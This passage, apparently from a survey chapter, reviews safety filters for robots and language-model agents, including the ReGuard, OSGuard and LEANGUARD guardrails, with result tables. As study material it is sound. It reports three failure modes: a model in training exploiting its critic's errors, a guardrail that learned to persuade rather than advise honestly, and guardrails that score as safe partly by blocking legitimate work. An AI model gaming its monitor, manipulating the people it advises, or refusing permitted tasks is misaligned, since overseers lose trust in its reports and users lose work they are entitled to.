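Sometimes the engineers can't retrain the task policy at all, because another company supplied it or nobody has access to its parameters. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, put a filter around such a frozen policy. Their critic gives each proposed action two scores, one for the risk of a collision and one for getting dangerously close. The filter responds in one of three ways:

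- If both risks are low, it executes the proposed action.
- If the risk is moderate, it searches for a nearby action with a lower score, and uses it only if it stays close to the original.
- If a collision is likely and the obstacle is very near, a recovery policy takes over.

Chen and Nan argue that a filter with only one threshold tends either to act too late for a small correction to work or to take over too often. Their critic accounts for direction as well as distance, so a robot 5 centimetres from a shelf and moving away gets a lower risk score than one 10 centimetres away and moving towards it. To give the critic enough dangerous examples, they collected data from several policies, including some that steered towards collisions.

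| Simulated task | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs with a collision | 58.7% | 29.0% |
| Large maze, runs with a collision | 65.3% | 41.3% |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle, runs with a collision | 70% | 0% |
| Arm lifting an object over a wall, runs without a collision | 9 of 150 | 130 of 150 |

In the last task, success also rose from 90.0% to 95.3%. In one run, the arm got stuck against the wall without the filter, but with the filter it lifted over. A frozen policy can therefore do better with a filter it was never trained with, at least when collisions were limiting its success.

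The zero for the reaching arm presumably covers only actual contact. On average, the filtered arm came within 13.2 millimetres of the obstacle, which is inside the 20-millimetre collision threshold the thesis sets for this task.

Chen and Nan tested only in simulation, and their critic receives distances and directions to obstacles instead of images. On a real robot, a vision system would have to supply those measurements, and its errors would add to the critic's.

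### When the action is text

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the arrangement to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and takes them by writing text. The table compares the braking vehicle from earlier sections with one of the paper's examples, an agent that manages a shopping cart.

| | Braking vehicle | Shopping agent |
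|---|---|---|
| State | distance to the wall and speed | the text of the web page and what the agent has done so far |
| Action | braking or accelerating | text that a program turns into a click |
| Failure | hitting the wall | a cart that costs more than the budget |
| Margin | distance to the wall | budget minus cart total |
| Recovery | full braking | removing the right items before checkout |

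The failure is what happens to the user's money, and the words may look harmless. Most existing guardrails for language models classify the text and refuse if it looks unsafe. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusing is also an action. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, declining to answer causes the crash.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with 1 billion parameters. They trained it in a simulator with the discounted reachability equation, so it learned both to score proposals and to write replacements. To write a replacement, it adds its safety score for each possible next word or part of a word to the original model's preference for it. This keeps the text readable while steering it towards safety.

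### Three tests of ReGuard

In the main test, the agent read a description of a road with obstacles and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. With ReGuard choosing every action, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A similar guardrail that had the exact positions did so in 85.2%. General-purpose models prompted to keep the car safe did much worse, and the best of them, GPT-5, succeeded in 39.5%. These models dated from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer models.

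Good labels mattered more than the training method. Pandya and colleagues also trained a recovery policy to choose actions that a judge had rated as safe. The policy succeeded in 44.4% of runs when the judge was another language model, and in 81.9% when the labels came from the exact-position guardrail.

When used as a filter around three other language models, ReGuard gave each its highest success rate. The main alternative was a retrained Llama Guard, a classifier that can only stop the agent. Stopping ended the simulation, so Llama Guard had the fewest crashes, but it did not increase the number of cars that reached the goal. Adding the recovery policy with the 81.9% success rate barely helped. The classifier checked only one step ahead, so it often intervened too late.

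ReGuard has a similar but milder weakness. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, because it overestimated the policy's chance of escape.

In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to get the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without safety training. The small model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to rank the three models.

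In the third test, the agent could only advise a driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's advice raised safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver responded only to urgent warnings, the advice raised them from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capitals. The correct manoeuvre was already in its prompt, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver. Its safety training rewarded whatever kept the car safe and did not separately reward honest advice, which would matter with a human driver.

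### Asking the agent to try again

Many guardrails for language models have no safety policy. *OSGuard* (2026) uses a prompted model to check each action proposed by an agent that operates a computer. If the model blocks an action, it returns an explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. Saunders and colleagues used a similar rule for some blocked actions in Atari games. This method needs no recovery training, but it relies on the agent that made the mistake to find a safe alternative.

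*LEANGUARD* (2026) repairs the proposal instead. It looks for a change to the agent's tool call, such as a different amount or recipient, that preserves the user's intention. It then proves in the formal language Lean that the edited call obeys the policy. This resembles projection, but uses a proof instead of a distance. The method suits rules that someone can state exactly.

When the output is only text, a model can delete what it has just written. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), a second language model, the critic, marks the words that break a rule, and the first model learns to go back and continue differently. The critic was right about 98% of the time on 100 hand-made examples, but a model in training can learn to exploit the critic's errors.

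Such checks help on some tasks but not others. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the consequences of each action and blocked actions with bad forecasts. By default, the same model acted and made the forecasts. The first two result columns below show scores out of 100 for office-style computer work. The last shows the share of simulated household tasks completed with confirmed safety.

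| Model | Obeying safety rules, without → with blocking | Completing the work | Safe household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking made all four models more compliant in computer tasks but helped only one of them in household tasks. It also used 6.3 times as much text processing in computer tasks and 3.2 times as much in household tasks. When the agent could consult the forecasts but could also ignore them, two models became less compliant in computer tasks.

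Zhao and colleagues then reversed the forecasts. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An ordinary guardrail may therefore score well on safety partly because it stops the agent from doing its task, like the shield that kept the one-legged robot from hopping. These were prompted models, so the results aren't direct evidence against a trained critic like ReGuard's.

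### Failure sets, fallbacks and simulators

The earlier methods assume that the designer knows which states are failures. It is easy to calculate how much of a budget is left, but nobody has a formula for how close an agent is to sending an embarrassing email. Labelled examples can replace the formula, but they can contain errors, as in Road Runner. They also fix the definition of failure at training time, so both Nakamura and colleagues and Pandya and colleagues would have to train a new critic for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) partly solves this problem for robots with a filter that takes the forbidden outcome as an input. Before a robot arm starts sweeping a table, a user can show it a picture of where objects must not end up. With a language-model agent, however, the user's wishes may change in the middle of a conversation.

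Robots that see and language models also lack a reliable fallback. Braking works for a vehicle and moving up works in Pong, whatever the learner was trying to do, but a robot handling bags has no single movement that works for every bag. A language model can refuse or backtrack before its output is sent, but it can't recall a payment or message afterward. The filter therefore has to act before the irreversible step. The classical shield relies on a proof that a safe action always remains, and that proof no longer applies.

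The last assumption is that a simulator is available in which failures do little harm. Saunders and colleagues could slow an Atari game to a speed a human can follow, which can't be done with traffic. Nakamura and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned world model but needed 150 deliberate spills to train it. Pandya and colleagues call the lack of simulators with reliable outcomes an open problem for many kinds of agent.

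Even a perfect simulator of the next step may not be enough to keep an agent safe. Zhao and colleagues ran each of Qwen's proposed actions in a separate copy of the computer environment and checked the result before allowing it. The safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. The agent still broke rules later in the task, after steps that had each passed the check.
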